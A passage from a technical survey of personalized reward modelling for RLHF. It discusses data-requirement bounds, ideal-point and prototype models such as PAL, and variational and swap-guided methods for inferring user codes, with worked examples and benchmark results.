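The number of unknowns only roughly indicates how many comparisons are needed. Each comparison gives one noisy yes or no, which is less informative than an exact measurement of a reward gap. But a penalty on large weights can make a model usable with fewer comparisons than unknowns.

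### A guarantee for shared functions

Park and colleagues derived an error bound that depends on this count in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. Their reward model is again a weighted sum of $K$ shared functions. The error is the expected reward that a user loses because the language model follows an estimated reward instead of the true one. With linear functions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound for a user is

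$$\text{error}_u^2 \;\lesssim\; C^2\left(\frac{K(DK+NK)}{Nn} + \frac{K}{n}\right)$$

The fraction with $Nn$ in the denominator is the error from learning the shared functions, which all $Nn$ comparisons help reduce. $K/n$ is the error from learning the user's own weights, which only that user's $n$ comparisons can reduce. The factor $C$ is large when the responses in the comparisons differ a lot from those the tuned language model will write.

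With separate heads, $DN$ would replace $DK + NK$. But the saving in comparisons is smaller than the hundredfold reduction in parameters, because the shared term has an extra factor of $K$. In the example, that term is about $326/n$, and the user's own weights add $8/n$. If the corresponding term for separate heads is $D/n = 4{,}096/n$ with the same constants, sharing reduces the number of comparisons needed for a given guarantee by a factor of about 12.

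The extra $K$ appears because every basis function must be learned well. The comparisons show how well the model predicts users on average, and a function that matters to only a few users can be badly wrong without changing that average much. Park and colleagues therefore assume that users' weights spread fairly evenly over all $K$ directions. Each direction then gets roughly $1/K$ of the evidence, so its error can be up to about $K$ times the average.

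They also proved that, for some problems, no method can guarantee an error below a constant times $\sqrt{K/n}$, however many other users there are. Other people's comparisons therefore can't replace the ones needed to estimate a user's own weights. As the number of users grows, their guarantee approaches $K/\sqrt{n}$, which is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$, or 2.8 for $K = 8$. They leave open whether a better proof could close this gap.

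The bound for an unseen user has nearly the same form. It assumes that this user provides as many comparisons as each seen user, though in practice a new user is likely to provide far fewer.

The guarantee has two further technical conditions. First, if two sets of basis functions produce almost the same rewards, they must be the same up to a rotation. This holds for suitably normalised linear functions. Second, averages over the sampled pairs must be within 10% of their true values for all candidate functions at once. For linear functions, this takes on the order of $D$ pairs. It is unclear from the theorem as stated whether each user must supply that many or all users together can. If each user must, the guarantee applies only after thousands of comparisons per person, which removes much of the practical benefit.

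The bound also has large constants. With all rewards between $-1$ and 1, those from the logistic function multiply the shared term by several thousand. The bound therefore shows how the error changes with $N$, $n$ and $K$, but a developer can't use it to decide how many comparisons to collect. It also applies to a more cautious procedure than LoRe or PReF. Park and colleagues keep every reward function that fits nearly as well as the best one, then choose the language model behaviour with the best worst-case result across all of them.

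When there is too little data even for $K$ weights per person, one suggestion is to sort users into groups and fit one set of weights to each group. More groups mean more weights to estimate from the same data. With fewer groups, the members of each group differ more, and the error this causes doesn't shrink as they answer more questions.

### More raters, or more comparisons from each

A developer with a budget for 10,000 comparisons could ask 10,000 people for one each or 100 people for 100 each. Barreto and colleagues analyse this choice by asking how far the loss that a reward model shows on the collected data can be from its expected loss on the whole population. They rescale the logistic loss to lie between 0 and 1. For one fixed reward model, $N$ raters and $n$ comparisons from each, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

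$$|L - \hat L| \;\le\; \frac{1}{3N}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,gN\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Here $L$ is the expected loss and $\hat L$ is the average loss on the data. $g$ increases with the confidence level and is about 3.7 for 95%. $V_{\text{within}}$ measures how much the loss varies across a single user's comparisons, averaged over users. $V_{\text{between}}$ measures how much the average loss varies across users.

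To see where the two variances come from, take a single rater and average the loss over their $n$ comparisons. The luck of which prompts they happened to see evens out, so $V_{\text{within}}$ is divided by $n$. But this rater may be unusually easy or hard to predict, and asking them more questions doesn't change that, so $V_{\text{between}}$ stays whole. Averaging over $N$ independent raters then divides the sum of both by $N$. Bernstein's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random numbers, turns this variance into the bound, which for large $N$ is close to

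$$\sqrt{\frac{2g}{N}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}$$

The bound levels off above zero as $n$ grows, but it falls to zero as $N$ grows, even if each rater makes only one comparison.

With a fixed budget of $T = Nn$ comparisons, $n$ from each of $N$ raters, the variance of the average loss is $(V_{\text{within}} + nV_{\text{between}})/T$, which is smallest at $n = 1$. If $V_{\text{within}}$ is 0.09 and $V_{\text{between}}$ is 0.01, the variance is $0.10/T$ with one comparison per rater and $1.09/T$ with 100. So 10,000 comparisons from 100 people would measure the loss about as precisely as 917 comparisons from 917 people. Barreto and colleagues therefore recommend as many raters as the developer can manage, but note that recruiting so many may not be feasible.

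$V_{\text{between}}$ measures how much a model's loss varies between users, rather than how much their tastes differ. It is low for a personal reward model that predicts everyone equally well, even when users want opposite things, and high for a pooled model that predicts the majority well and the minority badly. Personalising can therefore reduce the need for more raters, but it may not.

Training searches through many reward models, and one of them may fit the data well by luck. To allow for this, a second bound replaces $g$ with a larger number that grows with the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models in the search. Allowing personal rewards increases this number, so training generally requires more data. If all users agree, personal rewards can't lower the best achievable loss, so a pooled model is the better choice. The lower achievable loss can be worth the extra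 data when users disagree, but the bound doesn't show how much disagreement is enough. With no restriction on the models, the logarithm can be as large as the number of users times the number of prompts times the number of response pairs, which makes the bound too large to be useful numerically. Tighter bounds need further assumptions, such as logistic regression.

The recommendation of one comparison per rater causes a problem when the model has personal weights. If every rater ID occurs only once, the IDs carry no information, and the personal weights can explain any single answer. Unless the two responses score exactly the same on every basis function, setting $w_u = d$, where $d$ is the preferred response's scores minus the other's, gives the preferred response a positive reward gap of $|d|^2$. Scaling up these weights then brings the loss as close to zero as we like. This works for any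 basis functions, so the loss doesn't favour one set over another.

The same happens with up to $K$ comparisons per user if their difference vectors are linearly independent. With more than $K$, a user's answers can conflict with a wrong set of functions. Penalizing the weights, or requiring them to sum to one as LoRe does, makes it harder for wrong functions to fit the answers, but also makes what the model learns depend more on the restriction. This matters for PRISM, where Bose and colleagues had only about 3.8 training comparisons per user.

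Barreto and colleagues can still apply their bound if they treat estimating the weights as part of the model. Before the model predicts a rater's choice, it draws extra comparisons from that rater and fits the weights to them. If this takes 30 comparisons, "one comparison per rater" means 31, and a budget of 10,000 comparisons covers only 322 raters.

This changes the best split. With $a$ comparisons per rater set aside for fitting the weights and $n$ more for measuring the loss, the budget pays for $T/(a+n)$ raters, and the variance becomes

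$$\frac{a+n}{T}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)$$

This is smallest at $n = \sqrt{a\,V_{\text{within}}/V_{\text{between}}}$. With the same two variances and $a = 30$, the best $n$ is about 16, so the developer should collect 46 comparisons from each of 217 people. These variances are invented, and in practice the developer can use the same comparisons in turn for fitting and measuring, which reduces the number each rater needs to make. But when a model has to estimate personal weights, the best plan probably still involves dozens of comparisons per rater.

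### How much each person must contribute

Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, made the division between shared and personal costs exact for a related model. In their model, each user has an ideal point and prefers whichever item lies closer to it. Each item is a known list of $D$ features, and all users measure distance in the same way, with a metric that the model must learn. The metric has $D(D+1)/2$ unknowns and each ideal point has $D$. The average user must therefore provide at least

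$$D + \frac{D(D+1)}{2N}$$

comparisons. Canal and colleagues showed that this many can be enough if each answer reveals the exact difference between two squared distances and the experimenter chooses the pairs well. For noisy yes-or-no answers to random pairs, they get about $D + D^2/N$ per user, up to constants and logarithms. A single user on their own would need on the order of $D^2$. Once there are about as many users as features, learning the metric adds little to what each user must provide anyway.

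These are averages, but each user must also provide at least $D$ comparisons. Under any metric, we can usually explain up to $D$ of a user's answers by moving their ideal point, so those answers contain no evidence about the metric. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, showed that if each user makes far fewer than $D$ comparisons, the answers generally contain no information about the metric, even with infinitely many users.

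An exception occurs when the items have low-dimensional structure. A user who compares only items that differ in a few ways can help determine the metric for those differences, and other users can help determine the rest. For language models, this suggests giving each rater responses that vary in a few related respects, instead of pairs that differ in many ways.

With language-model embeddings, the full-rank result offers little help, since collecting 4,096 comparisons per person is infeasible. But if the metric has a low rank $r$, the number of comparisons needed per user falls to about $r + Dr/N$. With $r = 8$ and 1,000 users, this is 41, the same as for the weighted sum of basis functions. The proof by Canal and colleagues requires at least on the order of $D^2$ users, which is about 17 million for $D = 4{,}096$. They believe that on the order of $D$ users would be enough.

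They also tested the model on people's colour preferences. Forty-eight people had judged every pair of 37 colours, and each colour was described by its lightness and its positions on a red–green and a blue–yellow scale. One shared metric predicted choices slightly better than separate metrics when there were fewer than 20 pairs per person, but separate metrics did better with more pairs. Each person's separate metric and ideal point have only nine unknowns here, so people soon provide enough answers to fit them. The result also suggests that people's metrics differ slightly, so sharing one introduces a small error that matters once there is plenty of data.

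### When users are too alike

More users reduce the cost of the shared functions only if their tastes differ enough. Suppose there are two basis functions, one scoring how concise a response is and the other how formal. Every seen user has a weight of 1 on conciseness. On formality, half have a weight of 0.1 and half have $-0.1$. The average of $w_u w_u^\top$ over these users is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}$$

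If the model's scores are off by $g_1$ for conciseness and $g_2$ for formality, the average squared error in users' rewards is $g_1^2 + 0.01\,g_2^2$. An error in the formality score therefore has to be ten times as large as one in the conciseness score to affect rewards equally. Because the evidence comparisons provide about a small error grows with the square of its effect on rewards, learning the formality function as accurately as the conciseness function takes about 100 times as many comparisons. The model could learn both functions equally well if the formality weights were 1 and $-1$, but if they were all zero, it couldn't learn the formality function from any number of comparisons.

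A poor formality function does little harm for the seen users, because formality hardly affects which response they like best. But an unseen user with weights (0.2, 1) cares mainly about formality. That user's weights might be easy to estimate with an accurate formality function, but the seen users provided little evidence for learning one.

Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, proposes a condition that counts only the differences relevant to a decision. Imagine a rival model that gives all users nearly the right weights but has different basis functions, and that picks a worse response than the true model often enough to cost a fixed amount of reward. Write $g(x,y)$ for the difference between the two models' basis functions, after subtracting each function's average over the language model's responses to the prompt. Kang requires that

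$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w_u \cdot g(x,y))^2\big]$$

stays above some fixed positive number for every such rival. In other words, a mistake in the basis functions that leads to bad recommendations must also noticeably change some users' rewards, because otherwise their choices can't expose it. It is sufficient that $G$ has full rank, meaning that the users' weights span all $K$ directions. In the example, $G$ has full rank as long as the formality weights aren't zero, however small they are.

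Kang measures success by regret, the difference in a user's true reward between their best response and the one the model ranks highest. After each choice, the learner in the theorem refits the basis functions and all the weights, then samples new responses from the original language model, tilting the probabilities towards responses with high estimated rewards. If the diversity condition holds, its total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. This is because every rival model that would cause regret then predicts users' choices worse than the true model by at least a fixed amount. The sampling never rules out any response completely, so the learner keeps collecting evidence against these rivals, and the probability that it still selects one falls exponentially.

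Kang argues that if the condition fails, total regret must grow at least logarithmically with the number of rounds for any learner that keeps its sampling probabilities within a fixed factor of the original model's. The proof relies on two possible truths that give nearly the same rewards but recommend different responses. A learner can't quickly distinguish them, so it keeps making mistakes under at least one of them.

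The argument that the diversity condition is necessary appears to have a gap. Kang assumes that under every candidate model, each user's best response beats all others by at least a fixed margin. Two candidates whose rewards differ by less than half that margin must then recommend the same response. Kang also assumes that the set of candidates is closed and bounded. If candidates that recommend worse responses could have rewards arbitrarily close to the true ones, the set would therefore contain one with exactly the true rewards but different recommendations, which is impossible. So the diversity condition seems to follow from the other assumptions, and the theorem about what happens when it fails would never apply. Kang's result for data collected in advance is consistent with this. Its proof doesn't assume diversity separately, yet the number of comparisons needed to bring the expected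 regret below $\varepsilon$ grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

Diversity still matters for speed, because the fixed limit on regret can be very large when $G$ is nearly singular, as in the example. Diversity also matters for unseen users. Kang's theorems cover only a finite set of users whom the learner meets repeatedly.

Kang's simulation used ten diverse users and ten basis functions, and ran for 400,000 rounds at each of three sampling settings. In all three runs, total regret had almost levelled off by round 200,000, as the theorem predicts, when each user had made about 20,000 choices. No run used similar users, so the simulation doesn't test what happens without diversity. It doesn't test the benefit of sharing either, because the shared model had 350 numbers, while separate models would have needed only 25 per user, or 250.

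When Eldagla and colleagues fitted a single function to Community Alignment, nearly all the annotators' weights had the same sign, so these annotators may resemble the users in the example with small formality weights. The data would then contain less evidence about how people differ than the number of annotators suggests.

### What the theorems assume about people

Park et al. and Kang both assume that every user's reward is exactly a weighted sum of $K$ functions that the model can learn. If a user also cares about something else, some error remains however many comparisons they make. Raising $K$ reduces this error but adds more weights to estimate. With PRISM's median of 19 judgements, the ratio $K/n$ in the bound is 0.11 for two functions and 0.42 for eight.

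The embeddings can cause the same problem, for example if they don't encode whether a response contains a factual mistake. Barreto and colleagues' bound doesn't require the model to be correct, because it compares the trained model with the best one in the class. Experiments are needed to find out how good that best model is.

The theorems also assume a rule that connects rewards to choices. Kang uses the Bradley–Terry model and its extension to more than two responses. Park and colleagues allow other curves relating the reward gap to the probability of a choice, but the curve must be known and the same for everyone. Someone who clicks at random on a tenth of all comparisons doesn't fit the Bradley–Terry model, because they pick the better response at most 95% of the time, while the model predicts nearly 100% when the reward gap is huge. The prediction bound of Canal and colleagues is more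 robust, since it allows for general noise and only compares the fitted model with the best one of the same form. But they too must assume a particular choice rule to recover the true ideal points.

All these models give each user one fixed set of weights or one fixed ideal point. The Bradley–Terry model accounts for inconsistent choices, but not for tastes that change over time. If someone comes to prefer shorter answers, their old comparisons bias the estimate towards longer ones, so the useful $n$ is smaller than the number of comparisons on record.

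The proofs also mostly treat a user's comparisons as independent draws. In PRISM the comparisons are dependent, because the first choice in a conversation determines which model writes the later responses. We therefore learn less about a person from six conversations with three judgements each than from 18 separate comparisons.

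## Users as points in a latent space: ideal points and inferred codes

The ideal points in Canal and colleagues' theorems come from the psychologist Clyde Coombs, who proposed in 1950 that people prefer whichever item is closer to their own ideal. In *PAL* (2025), Chen, Chen and colleagues adapt this idea to language model responses.

Ideal points suit properties that people want in a certain amount, such as length. If a reward only rises or only falls with length, the user's favourite response is always the longest or the shortest available. An ideal-point model can represent a user who prefers 150 words to both 20 and 600.

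### Mixing ideal points from prototypes

An ideal point in a space of thousands of dimensions would again give each user thousands of unknowns. PAL, short for pluralistic alignment, therefore builds every ideal point $a_u$ from $K$ shared points called prototypes, $p_1, \dots, p_K$. The reward in the fixed version is

$$r_u(x,y) = -\lVert f(x,y) - f(a_u)\rVert^2, \qquad a_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,p_k$$

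A shared network $f$ turns the embeddings of a prompt and response into a point in a smaller space, and maps the ideal point into the same space. The user weights are non-negative and sum to one, as in LoRe. (Chen and colleagues leave out the minus sign, so in their formulas a lower "reward" is better.)

Suppose length, measured in hundreds of words, is the only property, and $f$ leaves it unchanged. With prototypes at 0.5 and 4.5, a user with weights (0.75, 0.25) has an ideal length of 1.5, or 150 words. The squared distance from this ideal is 0.25 for a 100-word response and 2.25 for a 300-word response. The rewards therefore differ by 2, and under the Bradley–Terry model the user prefers the shorter response with probability 0.88.

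This model is closer to a weighted sum than it looks. For any point $v$, and any points $q_k$ with weighted average $\bar q$,

$$\sum_k w_k\lVert v-q_k\rVert^2 = \lVert v-\bar q\rVert^2 + \sum_k w_k\lVert q_k-\bar q\rVert^2$$

The last term doesn't involve $v$, so it is the same for both responses in a comparison and cancels. If $f$ is linear, $f(a_u)$ is the weighted average of the points $f(p_k)$. PAL then makes the same predictions as a weighted sum of the basis reward functions $-\lVert f(x,y)-f(p_k)\rVert^2$, each of which measures closeness to one prototype. In the example, the two responses get weighted sums of $-3.25$ and $-5.25$, and the gap is again 2. If $f$ is a nonlinear network, the equivalence doesn't hold, and finding a new user's weights is generally no longer a convex problem.

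The fixed version also has a single ideal point for all prompts, so $f$ has to place good answers to completely different questions near the same spot. The prompt-dependent version lets the ideal move with the prompt:

$$r_u(x,y) = f(y)\cdot z_u(x), \qquad z_u(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,g_k(x)$$

Each prototype is now a function $g_k$, which takes a prompt and returns the direction in which one type of user would want the response to lie. Both $f(y)$ and $g_k(x)$ have length one, so their product is the cosine of the angle between them. Because the user weights don't depend on the prompt or the response, we can take them outside:

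$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\big[f(y)\cdot g_k(x)\big] = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

This is LoRe's model, with cosines as the basis reward functions. This holds however complicated $f$ and $g_k$ are, so adding a new user with a logistic loss is again a convex problem.

The two versions treat a user halfway between two prototypes differently. In the fixed version, equal weights on "50 words" and "450 words" describe someone who wants 250 words. In the prompt-dependent version, if the two prototypes point in opposite directions for some prompt, equal weights make $z_u(x)$ zero, and the model predicts that the user has no preference between responses. Weights of (0.9, 0.1) leave a vector of length 0.8, which describes a slightly weaker version of the first prototype's taste. The prompt-dependent version therefore loses much of what distinguished ideal points from weighted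 sums.

In both versions, a user must lie among the prototypes. If the prototypes are at 50 and 450 words, no weights can describe someone who wants 600. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that later work add prototypes as new users arrive. Before a new user has made any comparisons, PAL can use the average weights of the users it was trained on.

Chen and colleagues also prove a bound for unseen users, assuming that $f$ is linear and that the compared items are spread uniformly over a sphere. With losses between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the excess loss of the learned model is at most

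$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2+DK^2}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{n}}$$

The second term is the error from estimating the user's own weights, as in the bound by Park and colleagues. The first term shrinks only with the number of seen users, however many comparisons each makes. For $D = 4{,}096$, it falls below 1, the largest possible loss, only after about 17 million users. PAL works with far fewer users in practice, so the bound is much too pessimistic for planning data collection.

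### Two very different results on the same summaries

The published results on Reddit TL;DR come from a version of the dataset with artificial preferences. A majority of the users always prefers the longer summary and a minority the shorter one. Chen and colleagues compared PAL with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and with P-DPO, a variant that gives each user an embedding:

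| Method | Seen users | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, the same for everyone | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| P-DPO, one embedding per user | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| PAL, small network on frozen embeddings | 79.5% | 74.7% |
| PAL, with the language model fine-tuned too | 92.8% | 91.6% |

Both PAL models are prompt-dependent and have two prototypes. The larger one fine-tunes OPT-350M, a language model with about 350 million parameters. It has 6.3 billion fewer parameters than P-DPO, which makes it roughly a twentieth of the size, although the figure in the abstract is a hundredth.

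The 36-point gain for unseen users is mostly due to PAL receiving ten comparisons from each of them, while P-DPO treats them all alike. The users differ only in whether they like long or short summaries, so ten comparisons leave little doubt about which group someone belongs to. Even with two comparisons per user, PAL did better than the other methods.

An earlier version, *PAL* (2024) by Chen, Rege and colleagues, used the TL;DR workers' actual choices. It trained a fixed-version model with about 594,000 parameters on top of a frozen sentence-embedding model with 105 million. On data from the ten busiest workers, accuracy for seen users was 59.3% with one prototype (in effect a pooled reward model), 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten, compared with 61.7% for P-DPO. On the full dataset, accuracy was about 61% for seen users and 64% for unseen ones with every number of prototypes from one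 to ten, while an ordinary reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 65.8% overall.

So personalising raised accuracy by tens of points when the researchers built disagreement into the data, but by less than half a point with the original choices. Chen and colleagues attribute the small gain to how the data was collected. The workers followed written criteria, and the researchers who hired them dismissed those whose choices didn't agree enough with the researchers' own. This explanation is convincing, but the frozen sentence embeddings may also have missed differences in taste that a larger model could pick up.

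PAL was tested on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices between two computer-generated images. PickScore, the best earlier reward model, has 986 million trained parameters, while PAL's prompt-dependent version trains only 6.3 million on top of CLIP-H, a frozen image and text model. On the first release of the dataset, PickScore was slightly more accurate, at 71.9% against 71.1% for PAL. In the second release, 58% of the usable test pairs also occur in the data used to develop PickScore, so the two are better compared on the other 7,804 pairs. On those, PAL reached 70.0% when trained on the first release and 70.5% when trained on the second, against 68.0% for PickScore.

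These results show that a small network on good frozen embeddings can match a fully fine-tuned model, though the large frozen model still has to run for every image. But they aren't evidence for personal rewards, because Chen and colleagues report that PAL beats PickScore even with a single prototype, and that users agreed on 94% of the 12,487 training pairs judged by more than one user. To test personalisation on images, they had to add disagreement by tinting images and assuming that half the users prefer warm colours and half cold ones. When they tinted every pair, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices correctly and a pooled reward model 75.4%.

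In simulations, Chen and colleagues found that using several prototypes gave lower accuracy than using one when each seen user supplied too few comparisons. Unseen users also needed more comparisons as $K$ grew.

### Computing a code from a user's comparisons

PAL still finds each user's weights by optimisation. Variational preference learning, by Poddar and colleagues, uses a second network (the encoder) to compute the user's latent code directly. Kim and Kim (2026) describe this method and test it with two Llama 3 models in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

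A language model first turns the preferred and the rejected response of each comparison into embeddings. The encoder takes up to eight such pairs from one user, the set $D_u$. For each coordinate of the latent code it returns a mean $\mu$ and a variance, whose square root is the standard deviation $s$. In Kim and Kim's experiments, the code has 1,024 coordinates. The model then draws a code from this distribution:

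$$z = \mu + s \odot \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a fresh list of standard normal random numbers, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Writing the draw this way lets training adjust $\mu$ and $s$ by gradient descent even though the code is random. The reward model then takes a prompt, a response and the code, and returns a score $r(x,y,z)$.

The encoder and the reward model train together to maximise, on average over users,

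$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_u)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+,z)-r(x,y^-,z)\big)\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid D_u)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

where $q(z \mid D_u)$ is the distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, also called the posterior. The first part is the reconstruction term. It is the log-probability of the user's choices given the code, averaged over their comparisons. The second part penalises codes whose distribution differs from a standard normal one, the prior, which is the same for everybody. For normal distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

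$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j\left(\mu_j^2 + s_j^2 - 1 - \ln s_j^2\right)$$

The KL penalty is zero for a coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and about $2.3\beta$ for one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5.

The noise prevents the encoder from giving every user an arbitrary, very precise position. Suppose two users have means 0.3 apart and standard deviations of 1. Their sampled codes overlap almost completely, so the reward model has to treat them nearly alike. To separate them, the encoder must move the means apart or shrink the standard deviations, and either change usually raises the penalty. Training should therefore keep only the distinctions that help predict choices. This limit on what the code can carry is needed because the reconstruction term uses the same comparisons that the encoder has just processed. Without it, the encoder could store the user's answers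 in the code. The noise also makes the rewards change gradually between neighbouring codes, so a new user whose code falls between those of seen users gets a sensible reward.

LoRe and PAL instead learn a separate list of weights for each seen user, fitted directly only to that user's data. With an encoder, all trained parameters are shared, so their number doesn't grow with the number of users. The encoder computes an unseen user's code in one pass over their comparisons, without any fitting, just as it does for seen users. If the user makes another comparison, it can compute a new code.

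### When the reward model ignores the code

Kim and Kim found that this training often fails. The encoder returns nearly the same mean and variance for every user, and the reward model makes its predictions without using the code, which makes it equivalent to a pooled model. This failure, called posterior collapse, was already known from variational autoencoders, the image and text models on which the method is based.

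A strong reward model makes collapse more likely because its input includes the whole prompt and response. It can predict many choices from the quality of the responses alone, and the code can improve predictions only where users differ. Early in training, the encoder's output is close to noise, and the reward model can reduce its loss by giving the code little influence. The encoder then gets hardly any signal about how to improve. Once the code has no effect on the predictions, only the penalty still affects the encoder, so even a very small penalty pushes the means to 0 and the standard deviations to 1.

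Sparse comparisons make the problem worse, according to Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*. Their reconstruction term is a sum over a user's comparisons, while the penalty applies once per user. If an informative code improves the log-probability by 0.02 per comparison and adds a penalty of 2, it improves the objective only when the user has made more than 100 comparisons. Having few comparisons also makes the estimate of the user's preferences noisier, so the code is less useful.

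Kim and Kim's own experiments suggest that the penalty was not the main cause of the collapse they saw. They used simulated users from UF-P, a dataset built on UltraFeedback. Each user consistently prefers the response that GPT-4 scored higher on one aim, such as helpfulness or honesty. Kim and Kim counted a coordinate of the code as active if its mean varied noticeably across users. With two types of user, no coordinates were active at the smallest penalty weight, $\beta = 3\times10^{-7}$, but about 90% were active at ten times that weight. If the penalty had caused the collapse, the smaller weight should have reduced it. The penalty is also tiny even at the larger weight. If each of the 1,024 coordinates contributed 2.3 before weighting, the weighted penalty would total 0.007, compared with a loss of 0.69 for random guessing.

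The evidence on model size is mixed as well. In a simple test called Pets, users choose between descriptions of four animals, and the two types of user disagree only about dogs and cats. Variational preference learning predicted 99.7% of choices with the 3-billion-parameter Llama model but only 75.3% with the 8-billion-parameter one, where the encoder had collapsed. This fits the idea that stronger reward models ignore the code more easily. On the two-type UF-P data, however, the larger model kept at least as many coordinates active as the smaller one.

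Avoiding collapse does not guarantee better predictions either. On the two-type data, the larger model scored 62.7% with 91% of the coordinates active, while a pooled reward model scored 62.6%. The larger model's codes varied between users, but this variation hardly helped to predict their choices.

### Imagining a user with every choice reversed

To see what a working encoder does, Kim and Kim swapped the preferred and rejected responses in each of a user's comparisons, creating an imaginary user who always disagrees with the real one. On Pets, the collapsed encoder gave both users the same mean, while the working encoder gave them nearly opposite means, $\mu_{\text{rev}} \approx -\mu$, and about the same variance.

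When signed weights $w$ over basis reward functions represent a user, reversing all of the user's choices exactly negates the best weights. The reversal turns each score difference $d_j$ into $-d_j$, and the loss $\log(1+e^{-w\cdot d_j})$ stays the same if $w$ also becomes $-w$. Signed weights have this symmetry automatically, but an encoder has to learn it.

Kim and Kim's method, swap-guided preference learning, adds a loss that encourages it:

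$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu_{\text{rev}})\big) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell_{\text{rev}})\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the logarithm of the variance and $\eta$, usually 0.1, sets how much the variance counts. The loss is zero when the means point in opposite directions and the log-variances in the same one.

This requirement alone doesn't make real users distinguishable. An encoder could give every real user the same mean $v$ and every reversed user $-v$, and the added loss would be zero. It would have learned to tell sensible choices from reversed ones, which is easy when people agree about most responses.

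The other two parts of the method use the code more effectively. One applies two further transformations to the sampled code, each of the form

$$z' = a\!\left(z,\ \tfrac{c-c_{\text{rev}}}{2}\right) + b\!\left(z,\ \tfrac{c+c_{\text{rev}}}{2}\right)\odot z$$

Here $c$ and $c_{\text{rev}}$ are extra outputs of the encoder for the user and the reversed user, and $a$ and $b$ are learned networks. Half the difference between $c$ and $c_{\text{rev}}$ changes sign when the choices are reversed, so it represents the direction of the user's preferences. The shift $a$ depends only on this half-difference. Half the sum stays the same under reversal and determines the scale $b$. The transformations also allow the code's distribution to be non-normal. The last part uses the code to rescale and shift the embedding of the prompt and response before the reward model scores it, so the code can change how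 much each feature of a response affects the score.

With the 8-billion model, Kim and Kim measured these accuracies on simulated users:

| Method | Pets | UF-P, two types | UF-P, four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 60.7% | 62.6% | 57.4% |
| Variational preference learning | 75.3% | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| Swap-guided preference learning | 100.0% | 63.7% | 62.2% |

Kim and Kim found that with four user types, variational preference learning collapsed at every penalty weight they tried, while the swap-guided method never did. The swap-guided method added less than 1% to training time on the larger model. When they reversed a random quarter of the preferences, its accuracy on the smaller model fell only from 61.6% to 61.4%.

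The ablations show that the added loss isn't enough on its own. With four types and the larger model, using only that loss resulted in no active coordinates and 57.2% accuracy, as one would expect if the encoder gave all real users the same code. The transformations alone reached 59.1%, and adding the loss raised this to 62.1%. But the transformations and the rescaling also reached 62.1% without the loss, so it made little difference when both were used. It mattered more on the smaller model, where removing it lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%. The reversed user still contributes without the added loss, because the transformations also use the reversed comparisons. When Kim and Kim replaced the transformations with ordinary ones that don't separate the two kinds of information, accuracy dropped by about two points on both models.

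The swap-guided method's improvement over variational preference learning depends on which baseline figure is used. Barreto and colleagues cite 61.5% from the original paper on variational preference learning, for users with the same four aims, while Kim and Kim measured about 57%. If the two tests are comparable, the swap-guided method improves on the original result by less than one point. The two papers may have used different language models and selections of pairs, so it is unclear how often the original method collapses when its own developers tune it.

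### Inferring codes without collecting the comparisons

Koo and colleagues adapt variational preference learning to federated training, in which comparisons stay on users' devices (clients) and a server combines the model updates. Because each client has little data, the method replaces the standard normal prior with a mixture of other clients' code distributions. Each client learns how much weight to give the others using Gumbel-Softmax, which makes a noisy choice among options trainable by gradient descent. An additional loss pulls each client's code towards one of several well-separated prototypes, which the server assigns by clustering the clients' average codes.

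The experiments used HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Half the clients had only helpfulness data and half had only harmlessness data, so the method used two prototypes. GPT-4o compared the final language model's responses with those of an untuned model. With 100 clients and Gemma-2B, the method won 60% of these comparisons on helpfulness and 92% on harmlessness, while a plain federated version of variational preference learning won 53% and 80%. In a test with 20 clients, the method's win rate on helpfulness was 65% for seen clients and 63% for unseen ones, whose codes came from the encoder without further training. The plain version's win rate fell from 56% to 49%.

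The two groups are easy to separate because their data doesn't overlap. According to the method's formula, the code adds one amount to the score of "first response" and another to that of "second response", regardless of what the two responses contain. This could make a client favour whichever response comes first, but it couldn't express a preference for helpfulness. Unless the implementation differs from the formula, something else must explain the gains.

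### Inferred codes or fitted weights

An encoder's main advantage is that it needs no optimisation for a new user. For LoRe or the prompt-dependent version of PAL, this saves little. With or without an encoder, a language model has to run on every response the user has compared, and this step takes by far the most compute. Fitting eight weights by logistic regression afterwards takes almost no time. An encoder saves more when the alternative is to fit thousands of numbers or solve a non-convex problem. Storage hardly matters, since even a code of 1,024 numbers is small.

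The encoder also needs many example users to learn how to turn comparisons into a code. Kim and Kim's four-type training set has 111,272 simulated users, about 30 times the number of annotators in Community Alignment. A well-trained encoder can then use what similar users preferred to interpret a new user's first few answers. Weights fitted without a penalty lack this information and can be very inaccurate.

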